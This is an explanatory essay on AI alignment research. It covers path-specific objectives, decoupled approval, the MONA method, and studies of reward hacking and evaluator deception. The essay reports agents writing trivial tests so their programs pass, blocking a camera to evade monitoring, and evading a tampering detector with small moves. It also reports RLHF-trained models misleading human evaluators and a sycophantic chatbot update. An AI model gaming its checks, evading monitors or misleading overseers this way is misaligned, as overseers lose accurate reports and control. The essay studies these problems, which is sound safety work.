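Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to fill in the delicate state.

| Method | What replaces the real delicate state | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | The state that would follow from a trustworthy default policy | A simulation good enough to run that policy |
| State baseline | A forecast from a rule about how the state usually changes | Knowledge of how the state changes on its own |
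| Fixed state | The state at the start | A record of that state, and reason to expect little change |

A policy baseline might simulate a reviewer who receives only plain summaries. A state baseline might assume that the reviewer becomes slightly stricter with each month of experience. A fixed state would use the reviewer as they were on the first day. Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline to be the most principled method and the other two to be heuristics.

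With any of these methods, the substitute must not depend on the action under evaluation or on anything that action affects, because that would restore the path. It also must not depend on the policy being trained, because then the usual convergence guarantees would no longer apply. If the designer fills in the state that the agent's own behaviour would produce, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning.

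A poor default can lead to harmful influence even when no incentive exists. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give an example that bears on the fixed state. An AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob rates the conspiracy content at $-100$ in his natural state and $+100$ as a conspiracy theorist. If the AI maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them, it gets a higher total by converting him whenever more than two steps remain, because the later ratings outweigh the bad first one.

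Judging everything the AI shows Bob by his initial preferences solves the problem if he starts in his natural state. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to show him conspiracy content forever, although he would recover as soon as the AI stopped. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in* and treat it as an incentive to influence Bob. Under the narrower causal definition, the influence is a side effect, because the score depends on how well the content matches his initial preferences, not on how his preferences change.

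The designer could instead reset the fixed state to the current one before each decision. This avoids tying the assistant to an outdated reviewer, but it lets small changes accumulate. If each report makes the reviewer more lenient by a hundredth of a point, that more lenient reviewer becomes the standard for the next report. After a hundred reports, the standard has moved by a full point, although the assistant never gained anything by moving it.

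### Earlier designs as variants

Several earlier designs are path-specific objectives with particular choices of delicate state and default. The frozen model of the reviewer's marks uses a fixed state, and decoupled approval uses a policy baseline whose default action comes from the agent's current policy. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) analyse two more in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, both with the agent's reward function as the delicate state.

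In a small grid world, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two tiles hold the reward per rock and per diamond, and the agent switches a value between $-1$ and $+1$ by standing on its tile. The user wants only diamonds. The initial settings mistakenly reward rocks, but the agent can get them corrected by visiting the user. An ordinary agent sets both values to $+1$ and collects both rocks and diamonds.

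*Current-reward-function optimisation* has the agent judge future states by the reward function it has now. Let $\Theta_t$ be the setting of the reward function at time $t$. Instead of $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, the agent at time $k$ maximises

$$\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

This applies a fixed state to the reward function, but it doesn't remove the incentive if the agent anticipates that a new reward function would change its later actions. Such an agent avoids the user, keeps its mistaken settings and gathers rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore also describe an agent that plans as though its present reward function would govern all its future actions. This agent has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles, and it gathers diamonds as intended.

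*Counterfactual reward functions* use a policy baseline. The agent predicts which reward function it would have had if it had followed a safe default policy, then maximises that one. If the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there, the agent predicts that it would have been rewarded for diamonds, so it goes to collect them. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent may still have an incentive to make its actual reward function more informative about the hypothetical one. This is often desirable, but they warn that an agent seeking information about its user's preferences might forcefully interrogate the user. The agent may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

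Both results assume the reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. A reviewer who also hands out assignments breaks this assumption. Farquhar and colleagues allow the delicate state to interact with everything else over many steps, so their framework fits people better and goes beyond a similar 2016 proposal by Jessica Taylor, which mostly concerned one-step decisions.

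### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A short path leads there, but a person is standing on it beside a river, and the person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
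| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges the person into the river and takes the short path, earning 10 points. The researchers also calculate a corrected return, which subtracts 11 points for barging to measure what the designer wants. The ordinary agent's corrected return is $-1$.

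The path-specific agent is scored with a model in which the state is fixed, with the person blocking the short path. Barging would not clear the path in this model, so the agent takes the long one. It earns 1 point on both measures. Adding the barging penalty to the reward would produce the same behaviour, but the path-specific method is for cases where nobody knows how to write that penalty.

The agent still responds if the person ends up in the river for another reason. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with an agent that had a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. When it barged by accident, the person's actual position became the new fixed state, and the agent deliberately took the short path. Its average return was 1.43 and its corrected return was 0.9, which implies that it barged in about one episode in twenty. An agent that took the long path even after an accident would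 have had a corrected return of about 0.5, because it would have incurred the same penalties without receiving the 10 points. The researchers consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, because the agent adapts to the change without having caused it as a means to an end.

But the objective doesn't penalise barging. With the rewards in the table, an agent that barges and then takes the long path gets a total of 1 in the scoring model, the same as an agent that takes the long path immediately. A small penalty for delay would break the tie, but the agent would then avoid barging because of the delay rather than the harm to the person.

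### A better report that changes its reader

The path-specific agent gains nothing from barging, so any small disadvantage is enough to prevent it. A harder case is one where the action that best serves the permitted purpose also changes the person.

Suppose the assistant can write one of three reports. Report A deserves a mark of 1.0 on its merits, but it is so smoothly written that the reviewer gets out of the habit of asking for sources, which adds 0.3 to later marks. Report B deserves 0.9 and doesn't change the reviewer's standards. Report C deserves 0.8, but it is so charming that the reviewer adds 0.6 to later marks.

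| Report | Merit | Effect on later marks | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | +0.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.8 | +0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Ordinary training favors C, while the path-specific objective, with B as the default, favors A. Under the path-specific objective, the assistant gets neither credit nor a penalty for lowering the reviewer's standards. If keeping those standards intact is worth more than 0.1 to the company, B would have been the better choice, but the score doesn't include that value.

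In this example, removing the incentive halves the influence, from 0.6 to 0.3, but in other cases it can increase the influence. Suppose the assistant could also write a report D that is worth 1.1 but leaves the reviewer so suspicious of everyone's work that later marks fall by 0.5. Under ordinary training, D scores 0.6, and the assistant avoids it to protect its own later marks. Under the path-specific objective, D scores 1.1, and the assistant chooses it.

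### Stability

A path-specific objective is therefore safe only if the delicate state is stable, so that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box. Someone who presses the right spots can open it easily, but fumbling with it or using it as a mallet won't open it.

Computing distinguishes safety, which is protection against accidents, from security, which is protection against attacks. If a program makes users type a command containing a code repository's name before they can delete the repository, they are unlikely to delete it by accident, but the requirement won't stop an attacker. Requiring a secret password would guard against both. Path-specific objectives suit systems that resist accidents but not attacks, because they take away the agent's reason to attack.

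One example of ordinary behaviour with a bad outcome is enough to show that a state is unstable, but showing that it is stable is much harder. If deliberate actions can harm a state, an agent might take the same actions for unrelated reasons. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard stability as an empirical question and a matter of degree. They find stability most plausible for political beliefs, which already withstand competing pressures, and for systems that can be isolated, such as the implementation of a reward function.

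These cases still need checking. In REALab, even the agent with nothing to gain sometimes disturbed the blocks that stored the score. A reviewer who reads one assistant's reports all day is also less protected from influence than a voter who hears from many sides, since the reports may all push in the same direction.

### Preferences that drift anyway

Farquhar and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated content recommender that David Krueger and others built. Its delicate state is unstable by design. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each type of user has a preference for each type of article, which sets the chance of a click, and a level of loyalty, which sets how often they visit. A small neural network chooses the articles and earns 1 point per click. Clicks make users more loyal, and users become more interested in whatever the network shows them.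 The researchers treated preferences as delicate but loyalty as robust, because they assumed that a recommender may legitimately build loyalty through good service.

The networks learned to predict clicks, and every ten steps the training process replaced the worst networks with copies of the best. By default, this encouraged predictable users to visit more often and to develop even more predictable tastes. The path-specific versions changed the score used to choose which networks to copy. The fixed-state version calculated this score as though preferences had never changed. The state baseline assumed that each user's preference for their favourite topic grew slightly at every step, and the policy baseline simulated preferences under random recommendations.

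On average over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences, and the policy baseline slowed it marginally more than the others. They did not meaningfully harm accuracy, and they added less than 15% to the training time. Loyalty changed about as fast as before, as intended. Preferences still drifted somewhat, and even completely random recommendations caused some drift, because users grew fonder of whatever they saw.

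Accurate recommendations caused faster drift because they showed users the same topics more often. Another method, *context-swapping*, moves the recommenders to different simulated users at every step, so that a recommender has less chance to benefit from changes it caused. At first this slowed learning, which also reduced the drift. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, so preferences drifted more.

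The amount of drift depends on the simulation's assumption that people always become more interested in what they see, so we can't infer from the experiment how large the effect would be in real users. It does show how a recommender can change people just by doing its job well. The researchers also couldn't calculate a corrected return like the one they had calculated for barging, because they didn't know what would count as desirable behaviour towards users' preferences.

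### When the protected variable has a proxy

Farquhar and colleagues relate instability to a problem that the AI safety researchers Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman identified in 2021. A system with no incentive to influence a delicate state may still do so systematically if that state has *mutual information* with the score, meaning that knowing one helps predict the other.

A mobile game might match new players with opponents and earn money when the new players buy weapons. A player who loses to a stronger opponent with a flashy weapon may conclude that the weapon was the reason, and buy it. To discourage the matchmaking system from exploiting this, the designer requires it to choose opponents based on what the player would buy if their ranking of the weapons had not changed.

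This works when the choice is between a plain longsword that costs \$5 and a flashy sword that costs \$20 and is no better. Either opponent teaches the player that swords are useful. A player with the original ranking knows that the two swords are equally good and buys the cheaper one. The system therefore predicts \$5 whichever opponent it chooses, and gains nothing by choosing the one with the flashy sword.

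If an equally flashy mace replaces the flashy sword, it is still no better than the longsword. But players use a mace differently from a sword, so watching an opponent fight with one also teaches the player how to handle it.

| Opponent's weapon | Skill the player picks up | Player's ranking | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Original: equally good | Longsword, \$5 |
| Mace | Mace | Changed: mace is better | Mace, \$20 |
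| Mace | Mace | Original: equally good | Never observed |

To score the mace opponent, the system needs the last row, but it has data only on the first two. Two explanations fit that data equally well. If players buy the weapon they rank highest, the missing purchase is a longsword. If they buy the weapon they have learned to use, it is a mace. If the system learns the second explanation, it predicts \$20 and chooses the mace opponent. The protection has then made no difference, because the player's skill serves as a proxy for their ranking.

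More varied data might not help much. A few players may pick up the skill without changing their ranking, but they are likely to be unusual. For instance, one might buy the mace because it looks good. The system would then base its treatment of everyone on those few players.

Proponents of the causal approach can reply that the lack of an incentive was never meant to rule out influence. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) called the concept a *control incentive*. The later name, *instrumental control incentive*, makes it clearer that the concept covers only influence that serves as a means to utility. By this definition, the matchmaking system doesn't use the player's ranking as a means to sell maces, so the change in ranking is a side effect.

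This reply defends the definition but understates the danger, because "side effect" suggests an influence with no particular tendency to serve the system's goal. Here the system picks for every player exactly the opponents that a manipulative system would pick, and the game's owner makes the same extra money. Carey similarly warns that in the Q-learning example, a harmful influence may be finely tuned to the agent's objective even though one choice of graph classifies it as a side effect.

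Better estimates would solve only part of the problem. If the designer could establish that rankings determine purchases, the predicted value of the mace opponent would fall to \$5. In other cases, the permitted path favours the harmful action even when the estimates are accurate. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a user whose current views make them most interested in content that would radicalise them. A recommender with a perfect model of the user's original views would still show it. They call such effects *incentivized side-effects* and consider them an important subject for future research.

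The designer could also protect the player's skill, so that the system can't use it as a proxy. But each variable added to the protected set removes a way for the system to earn legitimate rewards, and with enough variables protected, the system might do no better than choosing opponents at random. A reviewer at the company who reads a report explaining a product's success in terms of revenue learns about revenue, and may also start judging later products by it. Protection would be especially awkward here, because protecting everything the reviewer learns would prevent the assistant from earning marks for being informative.

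### Counting the side effects

The *impact incentive* that Carey defines includes these side effects. It requires a baseline policy $\pi'$ for comparison, a measure of distance $\delta$, and a threshold $c > 0$. There is an impact incentive on a variable $W$ if every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta(W_\pi, W_{\pi'})] > c.$$

Here $W_\pi$ is the value of $W$ when the agent follows $\pi$, and $W_{\pi'}$ is its value under the baseline in the same circumstances. In other words, the agent must move $W$, on average, more than $c$ away from its baseline value to perform optimally.

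In the earlier choice between reports A, B and C, writing B can serve as the baseline and the change in later marks as the measure of distance. Under the path-specific objective, the only optimal choice is A, which moves the reviewer's standards by 0.3. The assistant therefore has an impact incentive for any threshold below 0.3, although it has no instrumental control incentive. If another report were also worth 1.0 but didn't change the reviewer's standards, the impact incentive would disappear, because one optimal policy would have no impact. The assistant might still write A, so it can have an impact even without an impact incentive.

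The graphical test is simpler than the one for an instrumental control incentive. A diagram with one decision admits an impact incentive on $W$ if and only if $W$ and some utility node are both downstream of the decision. The path to the utility node doesn't have to pass through $W$. If $W$ isn't downstream, no policy can change it. If no utility node is downstream, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, which has zero distance from itself. If both are downstream, there is a model in which the decision is 0 or 1 and both variables copy it. The optimal decision is 1, which moves $W$ away from a baseline of 0.

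The path-specific version of the reviewer's diagram keeps $A \to E$, because the report still affects the real reviewer, and $A \to T \to S$, because the text still affects the score. It therefore admits an impact incentive on the reviewer. The same is true of the diagram of any assistant that can affect both its score and its reviewer. To rule out this incentive from the diagram alone, the designer would have to stop the assistant's actions from affecting the reviewer.

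Whether there is an impact incentive also depends on the baseline. If the baseline policy is to write reports like A, the distance is zero, even if those reports have been lowering the reviewer's standards for years. But the impact can be easier to measure than a path-specific score. Carey points out that one can compare a variable's distribution under two policies by running experiments with each, without knowing what the same person would have been like under the other policy. The company could give some reviewers the assistant's reports and others the baseline reports, then have both groups mark the same test reports.

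## Persuasive but wrong actions that still win approval

A reviewer has to read a report to score it, and the report can mislead them. Suppose the assistant writes about a failing product, quotes only the regions where sales rose, and blames the season for weak sales elsewhere. The reviewer believes the report and gives it a high score. The influence runs along $A \to T \to S$, the path through the text that training requires. The assistant hasn't changed the reviewer's mood or standards, and nobody has altered the log that holds the scores.

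Decoupled approval and path-specific objectives both still allow an assistant to win approval for a wrong action by persuading the evaluator. Under decoupled approval, the assistant might never carry out the proposal that earns the score, but the evaluator still has to read it. A path-specific objective uses the score from an evaluator in their original state, who can believe a misleading report as easily as anyone else.

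### A wrong opinion or a wrong record

In decoupled approval, $\delta(s,k)$ is the evaluator's rating of proposal $k$. A misled evaluator rates $k$ too highly, so $\delta$ itself is wrong. This isn't tampering, because the recorded rating matches the evaluator's opinion. But it violates the assumption that approval is accurate, which Uesato and colleagues rely on and leave for future work to secure.

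In other cases the evaluator's opinion is sound, but the recorded score overstates it for certain proposals. For example, an assistant might submit its proposals as files, one of which contains code that makes the scoring program add 2 points to that file's mark. This breaks the assumption of query-independent corruption, because the corruption depends on which proposal is being scored.

Uesato and colleagues call one form of this problem *self-aggrandizing actions*, which are actions that, when taken, raise the feedback on queries about the same action. For example, an AI's flattery might make the reviewer prefer flattering reports.

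### A bonus that does not cancel

Let $m(k)$ be the merit of proposal $k$, and let $b(k)$ be the bonus it gains from the way it presents itself. The bonus may come from a misled evaluator or from a corrupted record, since the calculation is the same for both. With the query-independent corruption $c_{s'}$ from before, the recorded score is

$$\tilde d = m(k) + b(k) + c_{s'}.$$

The average update under decoupled approval is then

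$$\mathbb{E}[(m(k) + b(k))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}] \cdot \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)].$$

The second term is zero, as before. But $b(k)$ and the gradient depend on the same draw, so they can't be separated in the first term. Training therefore pushes the policy towards the proposal with the highest merit plus bonus. Only differences in bonus matter, because a bonus shared equally by all proposals would cancel. A wrong proposal wins if its extra bonus is larger than its shortfall in merit.

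Suppose an honest report has merit 1 and no bonus, while a persuasive but wrong report has merit 0 and a bonus of 2. Suppose also that delivering the wrong report adds 5 points to whatever the evaluator rates next, and that the assistant currently delivers it with probability $p$.

| Proposal scored | Merit | Bonus | Average recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 1 | 0 | $1 + 5p$ |
| Persuasive wrong report | 0 | 2 | $2 + 5p$ |

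With decoupling, the 5 points help both proposals equally, so they give the assistant no incentive to choose one over the other. The wrong report still gets 1 point more approval at every value of $p$, so the assistant learns to write it. Excluding the 5 points, average approval rises from 1 to 2 during training, while average merit falls from 1 to 0. A company that tracked only approval would think training was going well.

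Here the assistant still has an incentive to influence the reviewer. In the earlier cases of side effects, the assistant changed the reviewer but gained nothing by it. In this case its action gives the reviewer a mistaken belief about the report, and that belief raises the assistant's score. The theorem about decoupled approval is still correct, but it guarantees only that training follows the evaluator's ratings.

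Decoupling gives some protection against self-aggrandizing actions. Suppose that delivering a flattering report makes the reviewer add 2 points to the next proposal they rate, but only if that proposal is also flattering. Flattery has merit 0 and honest work has merit 1. Under ordinary approval training, each flattering report benefits from its own effect and scores 2, which beats honest work. Under decoupled approval, queries about flattery average only $2p$, where $p$ is the probability that the assistant has just flattered the reviewer. Honest work therefore scores higher as long as $p$ is below one half.

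This fits with what Uesato and colleagues suspect, that decoupling may still work if the agent is sufficiently unlikely to choose self-aggrandizing actions at each step. How unlikely depends on how long the effect of such an action lasts. If one flattering report made the reviewer receptive for ten reports, an assistant that flattered only one time in ten would keep the reviewer receptive about 65% of the time. Queries about flattery would then average 1.3, so training would favor flattery.

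### Mistakes that training can find

A wrong proposal can score more than it deserves without any skill at persuasion. Suppose the reviewer is too kind as often as too harsh, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and makes the same error each time it sees the same proposal. Among a hundred wrong proposals with merit 0, the most overrated will score about 2.5 on average, well above an honest report that the reviewer correctly marks at 1. Training that tries many proposals and reinforces the high-scoring ones will tend to find the overrated one, even though the reviewer has no general bias toward wrong reports.

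An experiment in REALab, the simulated world where agents can move the blocks that store their scores, shows how this can happen. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to detect tampering and subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward whenever the network suspected it. On recordings of a tampering agent that the network had not seen, it caught every episode with tampering. But a new agent trained against the network ended up tampering in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without reaching the detector's cutoff. It had learned to shift each block a little at a time instead of carrying one block to the desired place.

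The detector had a perfect record, but it was tested on tampering by an agent that had no reason to evade detection. Similarly, a company might test its reviewer on a sample of ordinary bad reports and get a reassuring result that no longer holds once the assistant trains on that reviewer's marks.

### MONA and the incentive it leaves

MONA, the 2025 method that combines myopic optimisation with far-sighted approval, addresses a related problem. Farquhar and colleagues study *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. Reward hacking is *single-step* if one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, and *multi-step* if an undesired strategy needs at least two steps to earn one.

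The misleading report about the failing product is a single-step hack. In a multi-step hack, the assistant might first propose a marking checklist that looks sensible but omits accuracy, then write inaccurate reports that satisfy it. The checklist earns no unusual reward on its own, and the reports would have failed under the old standards.

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits each action with the rewards that follow. At step $i$, it favours the action that maximises

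$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big],$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces the sum with an overseer's opinion:

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The agent can still learn to take steps whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer expects those benefits. Under MONA, the agent is rewarded for how useful the checklist looks to the overseer, but not for the easy marks it makes possible.

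Farquhar and colleagues use the graphical test for instrumental control incentives to prove the result mentioned earlier, that MONA removes the incentive to control later states and rewards. In their diagram, an action $a_i$ leads to a state $s_i$, which determines the rewards at that step and leads on to later states. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, every later reward is a utility node for the action, so there are paths

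$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \cdots \to s_j \to r_j,$$

and the agent has an incentive to control every state and reward from the present step onwards. Under MONA, the only utility nodes for the action are $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$. Nothing that happens after $s_i$ lies on a path to either of them. The incentive to control $s_i$, the immediate reward and the present approval stays.

A report that misleads the overseer about its own value gains just as much with MONA as without it. The researchers acknowledge that MONA cannot solve this kind of problem, and give the example of *sycophancy*, in which a model tells users what they already believe instead of the truth. They add that their result concerns only incentives from training, so a model might still pursue multi-step hacks because of a character its developers instilled.

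Whether a hack takes one step or several depends partly on where the designer divides the task. If the assistant submits a fifty-page report as one step, it can set up a false premise on page 3 and use it on page 40 in that same step. If it submits each chapter for a separate reward, the same trick takes two steps, and under MONA it has no incentive to plant the premise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make a step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

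### Writing easy tests

In one of the MONA experiments, an agent wrote the tests that were later used to score its work. The agent, a language model called Gemini 1.5 Flash, received a programming problem in plain English. It wrote ten test cases, each pairing an input with the correct output, and then wrote a program to pass them. Another language model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for whether they covered the problem. The program's score was the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

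The underlying model was already good at such problems, so the researchers prompted it to act like a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it. They acknowledge that this may have affected learning in subtle ways. They trained ten runs with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA, using the same rewards for both. Only ordinary reinforcement learning passed the program's reward back to the test-writing step.

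After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, all ten tests used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which was already in order. The agent's program returned its input unchanged and passed them all. Later in training, the agent usually wrote programs that returned a constant. Its recorded reward was higher than the MONA agent's, but its programs did worse on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA agent solved the sorting problem by calling Python's built-in sorting function.

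On that problem, the trick saved the ordinary agent only 0.016 points, because the correct program is just eight characters longer, at 0.002 points per character. On harder problems, easy tests also meant the agent didn't have to find a solution.

MONA's approval gave the agent no reason to write broad tests, because ten copies of one correct test could earn full marks. The MONA agent's tests were still more varied, with whole sentences and single letters where the ordinary agent used mostly single words. This variety presumably came from what the model already tended to write, and MONA removed the pressure to abandon that habit. A model that started out writing trivial tests might have kept writing them under MONA.

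MONA also left a single-step hack available in the same task. At the second step, the agent could have written a program that recognised each test input and returned the stored answer. Farquhar and colleagues point this out and argue that single-step hacks are often easier to detect, since an overseer can find this one by reading the program.

### Blocking the camera

The camera experiment uses longer plans in a much simpler world. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The designers want it to push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can then push both boxes into the hole.

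The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the step penalty never exceeds 0.5 points. Blocking the camera to push in a second box therefore increases the agent's total reward whenever it can do so. For MONA, the researchers calculated approval from a policy that pushes in one box as intended, so moving a box in front of the camera earned no approval.

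*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* gives the final rates for neural-network agents. The rates come from the original study's released data, except for those in the last row, which come from a new, much shorter run.

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
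| MONA with learned approval, short run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

An agent might avoid the trick only because it never discovers it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by starting MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the trick and took about as long to reach the intended behaviour as one trained from scratch. Changing the incentives was enough to remove the behaviour, at least when the approval was exact.

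The researchers also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera more often. When the approval was noisy, agents with very short horizons often failed the task, but some intermediate horizons still produced good performance without blocking the camera. If blocking the camera required more boxes, longer horizons remained safe. A designer could take advantage of this only by knowing how complicated the hack was, and in practice would have to guess conservatively.

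*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tested what happens when nobody can supply exact approval. In the run with learned approval, one classifier estimated the probability that a step belonged to intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it belonged to hacking, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. The agent never hacked, but it seldom did the task either. It had trained for only 1,536 steps, against roughly a million in the original study, and most settings had only one run. Since the agent could barely push one box into the hole, it had little chance to learn a hack that requires two. It is unclear whether longer training would lead the agent towards the intended behaviour or towards exploiting a weakness in the classifiers.

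### Approval from predictions or from outcomes

The reviewer usually finds out in the end that a persuasive report was wrong, because the product keeps losing money. One possible remedy is to wait for the outcome and grade the report on it. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a version of this idea by Liang and colleagues (2025), who show overseers the simulated consequences of a model's answers to reduce sycophancy.

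This remedy creates a new problem for MONA, because if approval depends on what happens after an action, the agent has an incentive to control what happens. The researchers describe several ways to produce approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | What can still earn a bad step a high score |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | A step that looks useful for the overseer's own plan |
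| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | A step that looks useful for some plan the overseer can follow |
| Delegates the prediction, for example to a prediction market | A trick that the predictors notice and count in the agent's favor without reporting it |
| Finishes the task in a simulator or the real world, then uses the result | A step that nudges the overseer into completing the trick |
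| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Any trick that works in the simulator |
| Uses the real outcome, as ordinary training does | Any trick that works in the world |

In the loan experiment, a model learned to hide information from a monitor. The experiment confirmed that multi-step hacking can return when approval is based on outcomes.

A designer has to choose whether the overseer judges the assistant's reports by predicted or actual results. The overseer's predictions can be wrong, and training will teach the assistant to exploit the mistakes. Judging by actual results makes the overseer harder to fool about a report, but gives the assistant an incentive to influence anything that affects those results, including the people who measure them. Farquhar and colleagues prefer prediction, combined with other methods that make the overseer harder to mislead, because they think overseers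 can more easily deal with one deceptive step than with a long plan they don't understand.

The preference can lower performance. MONA would find the best possible policy if the overseer could predict perfectly how well an ideal agent would do after each action. The researchers prove that if the approval instead reflects how well an expert would do, MONA performs at least as well as the expert, measured by the recorded reward. But it would probably not learn a move like the one AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, made in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move turned out to be brilliant, but it looked like a mistake to strong players, so an overseer would have marked it down. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, when they considered most reward hacking detectable and fixable.

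### People misled by trained models

Whether persuasive wrong answers beat good ones depends on how often evaluators make mistakes that training can exploit. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual method of training a language model on human ratings, often through a *reward model* that learns to imitate those ratings.

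The researchers trained small language models on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program. They paid 35 people with relevant experience to judge the reading answers within 3 minutes each, and 10 students to judge the programs within 10 minutes each. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

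| Task and source of the training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences of chatbot users | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

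The models' actual correctness hardly changed. In the second row, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random between the two answers. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions. In programming, they wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that evaluators look for.

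In the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset, because a pilot study had found that evaluators usually tried a few simple tests. The correlation between this reward and the evaluators' judgements was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between evaluators. The correlation between true correctness and those judgements was only 0.49. A model that learned to pass the evaluators' usual checks would therefore gain more approval than its correctness justified.

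None of the evaluators had taken part in the training, and each saw a given question only once, so the models could not have gained by wearing these evaluators down. The outputs misled evaluators one at a time, through the text, which makes this a clear case of single-step hacking.

The numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because the models came from an earlier generation, with about 7 billion parameters, and the time limits were strict. An expert with a whole afternoon would presumably catch more of the errors. It is still relevant that an ordinary training procedure, with no instruction to deceive, raised approval without raising quality. The researchers also tried a detection method based on a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did no better than chance here.

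In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of its release because it was excessively agreeable. OpenAI later explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had looked good in automatic evaluations and in trials with a small group of users, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

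The episode suggests that approval from real users can reward a model for agreeing with them. It is weaker evidence of how far those users were deceived, since a person may enjoy praise without believing it. OpenAI had also changed several things at once, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. Many users recognised the problem quickly once they saw it across many conversations, but someone rating a single answer can't see that pattern.

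### Persuasion at the level of experts

The models in the 2024 study were weak persuaders by current standards. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with competitive and professional persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among participants who had chatted about a neutral topic.

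Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points after about eight hours of paid research. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters then received about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Its advantage disappeared only when the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, with about 50 words per message and a delay of about a minute and a half.

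Without those limits, the AI averaged 294 words per message and made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 with them. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. Participants were poor at detecting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at just 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

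This last finding matters most for evaluators, because it suggests that a long report full of false details may not feel dishonest. But the participants were giving opinions on policy, where no answer was officially correct, rather than acting as evaluators, and nobody asked them to check claims or paid them for accuracy. The researchers had also instructed the models to persuade, so the study shows that current models can persuade people at this level, but not that training on approval would lead them to do so.

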